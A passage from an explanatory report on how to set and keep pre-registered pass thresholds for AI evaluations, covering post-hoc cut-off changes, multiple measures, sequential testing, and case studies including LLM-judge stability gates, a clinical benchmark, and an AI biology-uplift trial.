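The lower value is better based on how methods that ought to fail perform. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), AI agents choose laboratory experiments within a budget, and an agent passes a task only if it both finds good designs and predicts which untested ones will do well. Wen and Liu set the pass marks by running simple strategies that choose experiments without looking at earlier results, and predictors that use no new measurements. Each of these had to fail on at least 90 per cent of the repeated versions of a task, most of which divided the data differently. A reference solution, of a kind a domain scientist would recognise, had to pass the released version with a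 margin of at least 10 per cent.

The approach exposed weak pass marks. On a task about magnetic alloys, the best of the simple rules would have passed with a mark at 50 per cent of the perfect discovery score, so Wen and Liu raised the mark to 60 per cent. The approach also showed how much the marks depend on particular data. On a chemistry task, a strategy that ignored its results, or a predictor with only the starting data, rivalled the reference solution under three of the alternative sets of starting data that Wen and Liu tried. On another task, the reference solution passed only 6 of 12 runs that differed only in the order of the catalogue. Baselines of this kind can justify the claim that a pass requires some real ability, but not the claim that the ability is enough for any given purpose. For the transcript grader, the obvious baseline is a program that labels everything harmless,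 and the lower true value should be well above the agreement this program would reach on the same mix of cases.

The upper value can come from the performance of people or of an existing method. Abellan and colleagues mention competing drugs as one source for a target in late development, when a new drug has to offer something the others do not. For a grader, the natural comparison is a second expert. A 90 per cent gate is demanding but realistic if two experts agree with each other on 92 per cent of transcripts. If they agree on only 80 per cent, a grader could fail the gate while matching the first expert better than the second expert does. The laboratory has to measure the experts' agreement before it sets the gate, or it may set a target that no instrument could reach. Matching a second expert would justify using the grader in that expert's place, but it would not prove that either of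 them catches enough of the harmful transcripts.

Only a threshold based on expected harm deals with that last question. Suppose the grader will read 100,000 transcripts a year, 1 per cent of them are harmful, and the laboratory judges that it can tolerate 50 missed cases. The grader may then miss at most 5 per cent of the harmful transcripts, a limit based on the consequences of misses and not on what other studies did or other graders achieve. To set it, the laboratory must estimate how common harmful transcripts are and judge how bad each miss would be. Both may be very uncertain, as they are when developers of the most capable AI models set limits on dangerous abilities. The laboratory would set its threshold on missed cases, not on overall agreement. It would also need far more than 50 transcripts to test the grader, because even a grader that missed none would have to face at least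 59 harmful ones before the laboratory could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a true miss rate above 5 per cent.

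## What goes wrong when a threshold is chosen after the result?

A gate's error rates depend on the whole rule, including what the team would have done with counts it didn't get. The transcript rule gives an immediate "go" to only 4.5 per cent of poor graders, meaning those that truly disagree with the experts on 25 per cent of transcripts. That figure holds only if a count of 8 or more never produces an immediate "go". A team that picks its threshold after seeing the count is following a different rule, and nobody has worked out that rule's error rates.

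### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the grader disagrees with the experts on 9 of the 50 transcripts. The table requires a repair and a repeat, but the team decides that 18 per cent is close enough and commissions the calibration study. This effectively raises the cut-off to 9, at which 16.4 per cent of poor graders pass, more than three times the planned rate.

The false go rate is 16.4 per cent only if the team would have refused a count of 10. If it would have made the same argument for 10, the rate is 26.2 per cent. The team may not know what it would have done, so the false go rate of a post-hoc threshold is usually unknown as well as higher. The problem is that the team chose 9 after seeing the result. With the prices in the earlier example, 9 was the best single cut-off, and a laboratory that chose it beforehand would have knowingly accepted the 16.4 per cent rate.

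Sceptics can also change the threshold after seeing the result. A funder who distrusts the grader might see 6 disagreements and claim that the limit was always 5, or 10 per cent. That limit rejects 38 per cent of good graders, compared with 12 per cent under the original rule.

The team can also leave the cut-off at 7 and change the count. If it finds grounds to exclude two of the nine transcripts with disagreements, perhaps because they are unusually long or the experts found them confusing, 7 disagreements remain and the grader passes. A team that can always find two to exclude will pass every grader with up to 9 disagreements, which again gives a false go rate of 16.4 per cent.

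### Choosing among measures

Teams often collect several measures and decide later which one to emphasise. Suppose there are three, each with its own threshold and a false go rate of 5 per cent. If the measures are independent and the team may cite any one that passes, a poor grader gets a "go" with probability

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent

If each measure has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 14.3 per cent with three independent measures, 22.6 per cent with five and 40.1 per cent with ten. Measures taken from the same transcripts usually overlap, so the real rate for three will tend to fall between 5 and 14.3 per cent. Such measures can still differ widely, as Zhu and Zhang's three measures of ranking stability did.

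Naming one measure in advance avoids the problem. A team that wants to keep all three can make each threshold stricter, so that each has a false go rate of about 1.7 per cent and the total stays at 5 per cent. For a measure that behaves like the transcript count, the cut-off would have to drop from 7 to 5, and a good grader would meet each threshold only 62 per cent of the time.

### Looking again as data accumulate

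A team can also apply the same threshold repeatedly while the data come in. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the classical figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments. A single significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If researchers test at that level again and again, and stop as soon as one test succeeds, the chance grows with each look:

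| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level for each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The false positive rate is 37 per cent after 100 looks at the data, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of looks increases without limit. Repeated looking was normal practice when Pocock wrote. In a survey of cancer trials that he describes, 33 of 40 investigators had analysed interim results, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

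Pocock analyses a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma as if its organisers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. A test of those numbers alone gives a P value of about 0.04, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the combinations were equally good. With five looks, it would have to be below 1.58 per cent, so the result is not significant, and Pocock calls the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

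The effect is larger if the transcript team applies its 14 per cent threshold after every ten transcripts, because a percentage based on so few transcripts varies widely. Over five checks, a poor grader gets a "go" 29.3 per cent of the time.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, though it also cites simulations in which five looks raise the error rate to 14.3 per cent, almost exactly Pocock's figure. With the transcripts, five looks also raise the share of good graders that pass, from 87.8 to 94.7 per cent. But the team could have achieved nearly all of that gain with a single look and an announced cut-off of 8, which passes 94.2 per cent of good graders and only 9.2 per cent of poor ones.

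Group-sequential designs allow several looks at the data without inflating the error rate. The team fixes the number of looks in advance and sets a stricter boundary for each. Under Pocock's method, every look uses the same level, shown in the last column of the table. O'Brien and Fleming's method, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares with Pocock's, requires very strong evidence at the early looks and less towards the end. In simulations of online experiments that compare two versions of a product, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that uncorrected looks raised the false positive rate above 8 per cent with two looks and above 11 per cent with four. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries kept it near 5 per cent, and with one interim look they raised the maximum sample only from 500 to at most 519.

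A simple version for the transcripts has two looks. The team decides "go" after 25 transcripts only if there is at most 1 disagreement. Otherwise it continues to 50 and applies the usual limit of 7. The false go rate is 4.8 per cent, slightly above the original 4.5, and 27 per cent of good graders pass at the first look, with half the expert labels. If the team had applied its 14 per cent threshold at both looks, the false go rate would have been 11.4 per cent.

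Always-valid sequential tests go further and let the team look as often as it likes. One such test for the transcripts keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each agreement multiplies the score by 1.2, because agreement is 0.90/0.75 times as likely from a good grader as from a poor one. Each disagreement multiplies it by 0.4, which is 0.10/0.25. If the grader is poor, the average multiplier is

0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1

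so the score has no tendency to grow. A score that cannot be negative, starts at 1 and averages 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every transcript, say "go" when the score reaches 20, and keep the false go rate at or below 5 per cent.

A grader with no disagreements needs 17 transcripts to reach a "go", and each disagreement adds about five agreements to the requirement. A good grader takes a little over 40 transcripts on average. Allowing checks at any time makes the limit stricter at the fiftieth transcript, where a grader that has not yet reached a "go" can pass with at most 5 disagreements instead of 7.

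Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, proposed in 1945, is also based on this ratio. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War. Clinical researchers never widely adopted it, possibly because it may not end when the true value lies between the two values it compares. A grader with a true disagreement rate of 17 per cent would cause this problem, so the decision table still needs a maximum sample size and an action to take if the test reaches it.

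In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply group-sequential testing with Pocock's boundaries to AI benchmarks, and note that other sequential methods do not need a maximum number of looks. They used stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. In one exercise they discarded models that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the rest once they knew each score to within 2 points. This used 30 per cent of the test questions and removed 86 models early. The error rates depend on the observations being independent, and Arviv and colleagues left out the further correction needed when comparing many pairs of models.

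### Why none of this requires dishonesty

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-positive psychology*, used computer simulations and two experiments to show how flexible data collection, analysis and reporting inflate false positives. They conclude that in many cases a researcher is more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to find correctly that there is none. Each of these flexible choices, often called researcher degrees of freedom, can look reasonable. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers who add participants after a disappointing test often consider this legitimate, and may not realise that repeated testing breaks the test's assumptions.

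The problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that it arises whenever the details of the analysis depend on the data, because different data would have led to a different analysis. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* quotes their explanation that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. Gelman (2014), in *Questions about too good to be true*, applies this to a study whose researchers had not registered a protocol. They had been free to decide which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study, whether or not they had been "mining the data".

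The same happens if the transcript team, in good faith, rechecks the experts' labels on the disputed cases after finding 9 disagreements, but would not have done so after finding 5. The team runs only one analysis and every correction may be right, but the recheck can only lower the number of disagreements.

This problem is worse for AI because, once experts have labelled the 50 transcripts, the team can try another prompt, model or setting on them for almost nothing. Vaccaro describes a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one. If fifteen poor graders each had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass about half the time. Fifteen prompts tested on the same transcripts would make many of the same errors, so the chance that at least one passes is lower, but it could still be far above 4.5 per cent.

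Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 ways to show how much such choices can matter. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an earlier number pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. She calculated an index for each combination, in which 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

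The anchoring results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, stronger than the effect usually found in people. A researcher could choose among these specifications and report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even report consistent anchoring across three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check even though the three had been picked because they agreed.

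The spread isn't all arbitrary, because a distant anchor may really have a different effect from a near one. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models are subject to anchoring. The exercise does show that a single reported specification can be a poor guide to the rest. She suggests that researchers who want a general conclusion register the whole set of specifications and the rule for combining the results.

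Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and a dollar, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that pre-registration now has to set that limit. Published code lets others reproduce the final version but doesn't show them the versions that failed. A researcher could still try many versions first and register afterwards, so Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried in development. The researcher could answer falsely, but a dated record makes that riskier.

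### A pass mark that moved from 90 to 95 per cent

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 language models on the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and when a vaccine is due. Before running any model, he wrote a go or no-go rule with a pass mark of 90 per cent. The rule uses the 95 per cent confidence interval around the best model's accuracy, which is roughly the range of true accuracies compatible with its score. Models fail if the whole interval is below the pass mark and pass if it is all above. If the interval crosses the mark, the benchmark needs more questions.

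On 7 September 2026, when he already had results for 25 models, Epstein raised the threshold to 95 per cent. He argued on clinical grounds that an error rate of one in ten is too high for decisions about a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine, and that one in twenty was the least demanding standard he was willing to defend. He calls the figure his own judgement.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7 per cent. Its interval runs from 87.1 to 96.0 per cent and so contains both marks. The verdict is undecided under either, but the change moved the boundaries around it. Epstein's interval formula gives these verdicts for each possible score:

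| Pass mark | "Models fail" | Undecided | "Models clear the bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer correct | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

Under the original mark, the leader was 4 correct answers short of passing and 11 above failing. Under the new mark, it is 9 short of passing and 2 above failing. Two mistakes in the answer key could therefore make it fail under the new mark but not under the old one. Such mistakes are plausible because one general practitioner wrote all the answers and no independent clinician has checked them. Epstein has already corrected one outdated answer, which raised the leader's margin above failing under the new mark from one answer to two.

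Epstein discloses the change in unusual detail. He gives its date, the original mark, the reason and the verdict under both marks, and repeats this account in the limitations. Under competing interests, he adds that a "fail" would have continued the project and that the higher mark made a "fail" easier to reach. Because he reports the original mark and not only the 95 per cent one, readers can apply the original rule themselves.

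He identifies two other problems with the rule. It applies to the highest of 28 noisy scores, which is more likely than the others to be high by luck. It also sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the verdict after each new batch would raise the error rate in the way Pocock describes. The results support an estimate of the leader's accuracy on these questions, but not a claim that the best models pass or fail.

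### A registered endpoint and a later estimate

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 participants had access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while 76 had only the internet. The registered primary endpoint was completion of three tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus.

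Four participants with AI access completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, so the trial found no significant benefit. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which is still inside the interval. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the registered measure, access to these models did not measurably increase completion of the whole sequence, and completion was rare in both groups in this trial.

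Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that pooled all five laboratory tasks in the study. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the effect has an 85.5 per cent probability of being positive. The interval is wide enough to include no effect or a moderate reduction. They compared four models and got broadly similar pooled estimates, so the figure does not depend on which of the four they chose. But they turned to pooling because they had seen how few people finished, and they used the model to answer a different question from the one they had registered.

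The estimate is useful for planning the next trial and as a rough guide to how large the average benefit could be, but it does not mean the trial passed its test of whether AI helps novices. A developer also cannot cite the registered result as proof of safety, because the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Both results provide little evidence about newer models.

In the cell culture task, the choice of which participants to include determined whether the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Among all participants, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). The researchers had specified both analyses in advance and made the one with all participants primary, so readers know which to weigh more. They had also planned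 to test several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which is another reason to treat the second result cautiously.

Hong and colleagues also changed some criteria. For example, after the trial they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value. They did this before the analysts knew which participants had used AI, so they could not choose the threshold to favour one group.

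### When the new threshold is better

A team may learn later that its original threshold was wrong. The transcript team might do its cost calculation only after seeing 9 disagreements, and find that 9 is the best single cut-off. Nine disagreements in 50 are also the same evidence about the grader whatever threshold the table contained. It seems unreasonable to ignore a better threshold just because someone thought of it after the result.

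The team has a point about the funding decision. On the earlier assumptions, 9 disagreements reduce the chance that the grader is good from 40 to about 24 per cent, and commissioning the study is still worth about 3.5 units on average. The funder could reasonably pay for it, knowing that the odds are about three to one against the grader being good. But the team cannot report that the grader passed a gate that stops 95 per cent of poor graders. The calculation also assumes that the 9 was not picked from several results, so it would mislead the funder if 9 was the best result from fifteen prompts.

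Testing the grader again before deciding is worth more than arguing over the cut-off. A second sample of 50 transcripts costs 2 units, and the retest raises the expected value from 3.5 to about 14 units, whether the new table sets the cut-off at 7 or at 9. If the team thinks 9 is the right cut-off, it can write 9 into that table before anyone labels a transcript. The table will then show that a poor grader has a 16.4 per cent chance of passing the new test.

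The same applies to AusClinBench. Epstein's clinical reason for choosing 95 per cent was as good in July as in September, and 95 may well be the better threshold. He himself writes that any regulatory standard would need a threshold set before the results are known. He estimates that if the leader kept its present accuracy, it would take about 350 questions to place its whole interval below 95 per cent. A clean test would need all of those questions to be new, because adding questions to the existing 137 would mean counting 127 answers already known to be correct.

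## What happened when AI evaluation studies bound themselves to gates?

Setting a threshold in advance and keeping to it avoids the errors of a post-hoc threshold, but the threshold can still be bad. Zhu and Zhang set the thresholds for their LLM judges before seeing the results and did not change them afterwards. Both campaigns failed a gate and stopped. Zhu and Zhang then measured how steady such judges can be and concluded that none could have passed.

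### Two campaigns that never reached their question

Zhu and Zhang wanted to learn whether an LLM can judge a solution from part of it. In their first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the judge, saw the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and answered A or B, one of which stood for "correct". An LLM assigns a probability to each thing it might write next, and Zhu and Zhang used the probability of the letter for "correct" as the judge's estimate that the solution was correct. A program checked the final answers by exact arithmetic, so the grading did not depend on any model.

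The first version of the judge failed because its rankings depended on which meanings the letters A and B were given. When the researchers swapped the meanings, the judge's ranking of the four solutions tended to reverse. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.632, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The researchers repaired the judge by asking every question twice, once with each assignment of the letters, and averaging the two results.

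The researchers then tested the repaired judge against the stability gate by repeating a tenth of the measurements. The median change in the estimates was 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the limit of 0.03. The rankings based on those estimates changed a lot. The median correlation between the first ranking and the repeat was 0.400, but the gate required 0.90, which only 2 of the 31 usable groups reached. This requirement was stricter than it looks, because swapping two neighbours among four solutions already lowers the correlation to 0.8. Ties aside, a median of 0.90 therefore requires more than half of the groups to come back in exactly the same order.

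Zhu and Zhang's second campaign ended at the replay gate. To pass, a judge that ranks ten solutions had to repeat 99 of 100 complete rankings when given identical requests a day later, and it repeated only 78. An earlier version of the gate also passed judges whose probabilities changed by no more than 0.02 on average, but the new judge returned no probabilities, so it could pass only on exact matches. The researchers now advise rechecking a gate whenever the instrument changes.

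Neither of the two failed runs showed a software fault. Every request received a usable reply, and nothing the provider disclosed about the model changed. Zhu and Zhang therefore recommend reporting whether the software worked separately from how reliable the measurement was.

### Why the rankings would not repeat

The first failure occurred because the noise was too large compared with the differences between solutions. An instrument's noise floor is how much its readings vary when nothing it is meant to measure has changed. Here the typical variation was 0.0067 and the largest was 0.167. In a typical group, the highest and lowest estimates for the four solutions were only 0.011 apart, and the two closest were 0.0000000003 apart. The typical noise was about 20 million times that smallest gap, so a repeat was about as likely to reverse the order of those two solutions as to preserve it. Twelve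 of the 32 groups contained exact ties.

The poor result was largely due to the choice of problems. About 78 per cent of the solutions were correct, and for 84 per cent of the problems the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, which left little to rank. The rankings were most repeatable when the judge saw half of the steps, with a median correlation of 0.769. The median correlation was zero at a quarter of the steps, where the solutions had barely diverged, and at the end, where the judge could see the final answers, so all the correct solutions looked alike.

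Averaging more readings usually reduces noise, so Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that gives many yes-or-no readings of each partial solution, and averaged them. Across 500 runs of each setting, the median correlation was 0.33 with 8 readings and 0.57 with 500 readings. The 500-reading version would need 748,000 calls to the model, and it failed the gate in every run.

Averaging reduces the noise but does not change the gaps between solutions. Near the middle of the probability scale, separating two solutions 0.0000000003 apart would take more than a billion billion readings of each, and no number of readings can separate an exact tie. The simulation treats the recorded estimates as the true probabilities, so its results apply to this set of problems and not to LLM judges in general.

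The second campaign used a strict measure that magnified small changes. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swapped pair makes the whole ranking count as changed. Across the 100 replays, 64 of 4,500 pairs changed order, but they were spread over 22 rankings. In 11 of those rankings, the only change was a swap between two neighbours. This is why agreement was lower on complete rankings (0.78) than on the top solution (0.95) or on pairs (0.986). If pairs changed independently, each pair would have to keep its order 99.98 per cent of the time for complete rankings to match 99 per cent of the time.

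### Whether any judge could have passed

Zhu and Zhang first called the second failure "overnight drift" because they assumed that something had changed at the provider between the two days. Their follow-up refuted this. They sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, and the median agreement was 80.5 per cent between runs on the same day and 80.0 per cent between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5 and 81.0 per cent. The judge's answers varied about as much within an afternoon as they did overnight, so the waiting period had added nothing.

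Changing the provider did not help either. In a test of models from four providers, median same-day agreement ranged from 74 to 88 per cent. A model on a private server reached 92.8 per cent when the server was quiet, or 98.7 per cent excluding malformed replies, but agreement fell to 83 per cent when other requests kept the server busy. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. The private-server test shows that heavy traffic can cause instability of this size, but not that it did so at the four providers.

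Zhu and Zhang use this evidence to criticise their own gates. They had set both thresholds for quantities that nobody had measured in a pilot, and they argue that no instrument of the kind they were testing could have reached either one. The argument is strong for the replay gate, because none of the arrangements they tried reached 99 per cent. It is weaker for the ranking gate, because the data come from one judge and one set of problems, and the same judge might have done much better on solutions that differed clearly in quality.

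A gate that stops good and poor instruments alike has a false stop rate of 100 per cent, so failing it is almost no evidence about the particular instrument. The judge was too unstable to support any conclusion that depended on exact rankings, but the researchers learned this from the measured agreement of 78 per cent rather than from the gate, and a pilot would also have given them that figure.

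### Pilot, simulate, then freeze

Zhu and Zhang recommend a fixed order of work. The team first runs a pilot that repeats unchanged measurements to find the noise floor, and records the size of the differences the instrument will have to detect. It then simulates the proposed gate with a healthy instrument and a degraded one to obtain the gate's operating characteristic. The healthy instrument should pass at least 90 per cent of the time and the degraded one at most 10 per cent. The team freezes the threshold only if the gate separates the two, recording it and making no further changes before the real data arrive.

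For the replay gate, the binomial formula can replace the simulation. The table below gives the chance of at least 99 matches in 100 for several ways of producing a ranking, assuming that the requests vary independently. The last three rows use a method that Zhu and Zhang simulated, in which the software combines the rankings from several calls by adding the points each solution earns for its position.

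| How each ranking is produced | Agreement between two readings | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the original provider | 80.5% | under 0.01% |
| One call to the steadiest of the four providers | 87.9% | under 0.01% |
| One call to a quiet private server | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| Three calls combined | 94% | 1.5% |
| Five calls combined | 98% | 40% |
| Nine calls combined | 99.9% | 99.5% |

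An instrument needs a true agreement of about 99.5 per cent to pass the 99 per cent gate nine times in ten. Zhu and Zhang say that a gate on complete rankings can be passed with five to nine calls per measurement. By this calculation, an instrument using five calls would still fail the 99 per cent gate more often than not, and one using nine would nearly always pass. The figures for combined calls come from a simulation based on one provider's noise, so a team using another provider would need its own pilot.

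They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 calls, 2 per cent of the 52,988 requests attempted in the two campaigns, would have exposed both gates. The estimate is plausible, because the repeats that failed the first gate took 544 calls, including the original readings, and the replay test took 200. However, they made it in hindsight, when they already knew which quantities to measure.

The pilot would have saved mostly time, because the two campaigns together cost only about 31 yuan. In a programme where the next stage involves paying experts to label thousands of cases, an unreachable gate could do far more harm by ending work on a grader that was worth the calibration study.

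The threshold should come from what the later conclusion requires, even when a pilot has already been run. A team that finds 80 per cent agreement in a pilot could be tempted to set the gate at 75 per cent and then announce a pass. The pilot shows whether the instrument can reach the required threshold. If it can't, the team can improve the measurement, for instance by combining nine calls, or give up the conclusion.

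Even a perfectly steady judge would need calibration. In a later experiment, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with an error of known size. The judge ranked the correct solution above the flawed one in 76 to 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. The kind of error mattered more than the size. For one kind of large error, the judge ranked the correct solution higher in only a third of 36 comparisons, which is worse than chance and would have been hidden in a calibration study that pooled all the errors.

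### Three gates in studies of computing cost

Three other studies from 2026 set gates in advance for more efficient ways to train or run language models. They aren't safety studies, but their researchers faced the same choices about thresholds, measures and what to do after a failure.

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One way to save computing time is to ask such a model for its current answer at intervals and stop the reasoning once several answers in a row agree. The researchers listed 3,520 versions of this stopping rule and set three gates. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point and required the model to generate at least 10 per cent less text. The loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points and required 30 per cent less text. The researchers also committed to reporting,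 as the finding, any gate that no version passed.

None of the 3,520 rules passed any of the gates. Forty kept the accuracy loss within 1 point, but the best of them saved only 0.2 per cent of the text. Agreement was a poor sign that the reasoning had finished. On one problem, the model gave the same wrong answer at 27 checks in a row before reaching the right one.

Mo and colleagues also put a different method through the same gates, one that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. It passed all three, and at the strictest it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28 per cent. The gates were therefore reachable, so the failure counts against the agreement rules in a way that the failed replay test could not count against one particular judge. (In an appendix, the researchers write that the strictest gate was empty for the confidence method too, which contradicts their main results.)

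How badly the agreement rules failed depends on the weighting. The plan gave equal weight to 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed, some with only 6 or 8 problems. If every problem counts equally, the best rule within the 1-point limit saves 9.1 per cent, just short of the required 10. The choice of data also mattered. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the strictest gate, and 364 of those also passed it on the final test problems. None passed it on the development problems, which the plan had designated as the basis for the decision. A team free to choose its data afterwards could have reported hundreds of working rules. But with sets this small, chance may have made the gate unusually hard to pass on the development problems, and Mo and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to the two smallest sets.

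*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) studied a different kind of model, which passes its input through the same layers up to four times and can save work by stopping after fewer passes. To pass the study's gate, a newly trained classifier had to save at least 2 percentage points more of this work than the model's built-in stopping signal. On development data it saved 2.4 points less, so the study stopped there. Which of the two won depended on how the settings for each were chosen.

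For each signal, Pagadala had chosen the cut-off that saved the most work while losing no more than 1 point of accuracy on the development data. An exploratory analysis after the stop used a stricter rule, which also required the upper confidence limit of the loss to stay within 1 point. Under that rule, the classifier led by 5.3 points.

Pagadala did not use this finding to reopen the failed gate, but wrote a new protocol with the stricter selection rule and a table of verdicts that included "inconclusive", then applied the protocol in a single run to 8,517 questions that had been kept sealed. On the three main benchmarks, the classifier saved 5.3 points more than the built-in signal (95 per cent interval 4.9 to 5.7), which was a pass under the protocol. With the original selection rule, the classifier again saved less than the built-in signal on the same questions, by 2.2 points.

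Neither comparison settles which signal is better. In five of six cases, the settings chosen under the original selection rule lost more accuracy on the sealed questions than the study's 1-point limit allowed. Under the stricter rule, the classifier lost 0.39 points of accuracy on average and the built-in signal lost 0.08, so part of the classifier's extra saving came from giving up more accuracy. A simple signal that needs no training did about as well as the classifier. A decision table has to include the method for choosing settings, because changing that method can reverse the verdict.

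The third study, *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026), compared twelve recipes for training small language models in runs of a few minutes, then 60 minutes, then 12 hours, with fewer recipes at each stage. It measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. In the 12-hour runs, the main challenger had to come within 0.010 of a reference recipe in all four combinations of machine and random seed, although a looser threshold was readily available. Its largest gap was 0.023, so it failed.

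The challenger's average gap of 0.019 would have passed the rule for the other remaining recipe, a smaller model, which set a limit of 0.020 on the average gap. The smaller model failed that rule with an average gap of 0.033. Chavarro Polania kept to the declared rules, published a table of how each recipe would have fared under other limits, and did not start a 24-hour run. The thresholds were policy choices for this one set-up, and no calculation of error rates supported them.

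It is also unclear how much the outcome still depended on the last gate. Chavarro Polania wrote each gate before the next stage, and this one belongs to the second of two rounds of 12-hour runs. If it dates from between the rounds, the challenger had already failed, because its gaps in the first round were 0.016 and 0.023.

The 12-hour runs used 144 hours of processor time. Continuing with all four recipes from the 60-minute stage would have taken 192 hours, and continuing with all nine from the repeated 10-minute stage would have taken 432. These savings are real only if none of the dropped recipes would have won, which nobody tested. The short runs predicted the final order poorly. The reference recipe ranked tenth on one machine and eighth on the other after 5 minutes, and fourth on average in the repeated 10-minute runs, but it came first in all four 12-hour comparisons. It stayed in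 the programme only because the plan reserved a place for it whatever its rank. The later stages used different random seeds and the reference was the largest of the three finalists, so longer training may not be the reason it rose.

### What self-registration can prove

All of these studies are recent preprints, and outsiders have to take much of each timetable on trust. Mo and colleagues state that "preregistered" in their paper means fixed and hashed in their own repository, not deposited with an outside registry. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It can show that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when that happened. Whoever creates a software repository can set the dates in its history, so those dates are convincing only if someone outside the team saw the plan or its hash at the time.

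A private record also can't show how many plans a team wrote. The team could draft ten protocols with different thresholds, run the study and publish the protocol that best fits the results. An outside registry doesn't fully prevent this, but it dates each plan independently and can keep a record of plans that never led to a paper.

The papers disclose facts that weaken them, which is some evidence of good faith. Zhu and Zhang list eleven sets of runs or designs that they excluded, and report that they decided part of the second campaign's plan after seeing two development results, though they set the 99 per cent replay gate before the replay. They share the models' raw replies only on request, so a reader of the public files can check the analysis but not the replies behind it. Pagadala reports that starting the program a second time by mistake overwrote the log of the successful test, although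 the results file survived.

Some studies pass their pre-registered gates. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) presents a method for predicting when a model in training will acquire an ability, which matters for safety if the ability is dangerous. Howe trained 30 small models and measured how long the ability to copy a repeated sequence took to appear after an early sign inside the model. Howe then froze the forecast interval and tested it on ten new training runs with a changed design. The gate required the interval to contain the true time in at least 7 of the 10 runs, and the interval did so in all 10. This was a moderate test, since an interval that was right only half the time would pass about 17 per cent of the time. Howe also reports that four criteria for abandoning a claim were met elsewhere in the programme. Here too, the registration is a series of dated entries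 in the author's own repository.

These papers cannot show how often teams keep to their gates. A team that failed a gate, replaced it and carried on has little reason to mention the original, and a team that stopped may publish nothing, so the published cases come mostly from teams that kept to their gates and thought the result worth reporting.

These researchers also lost little by keeping to their gates. Zhu and Zhang gave up a research question after spending about 31 yuan on model calls, and Chavarro Polania gave up a 24-hour run. A company with a model ready for release has much more to lose by stopping, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would behave at its own gate.

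## How do frontier AI developers decide that a model needs further testing?

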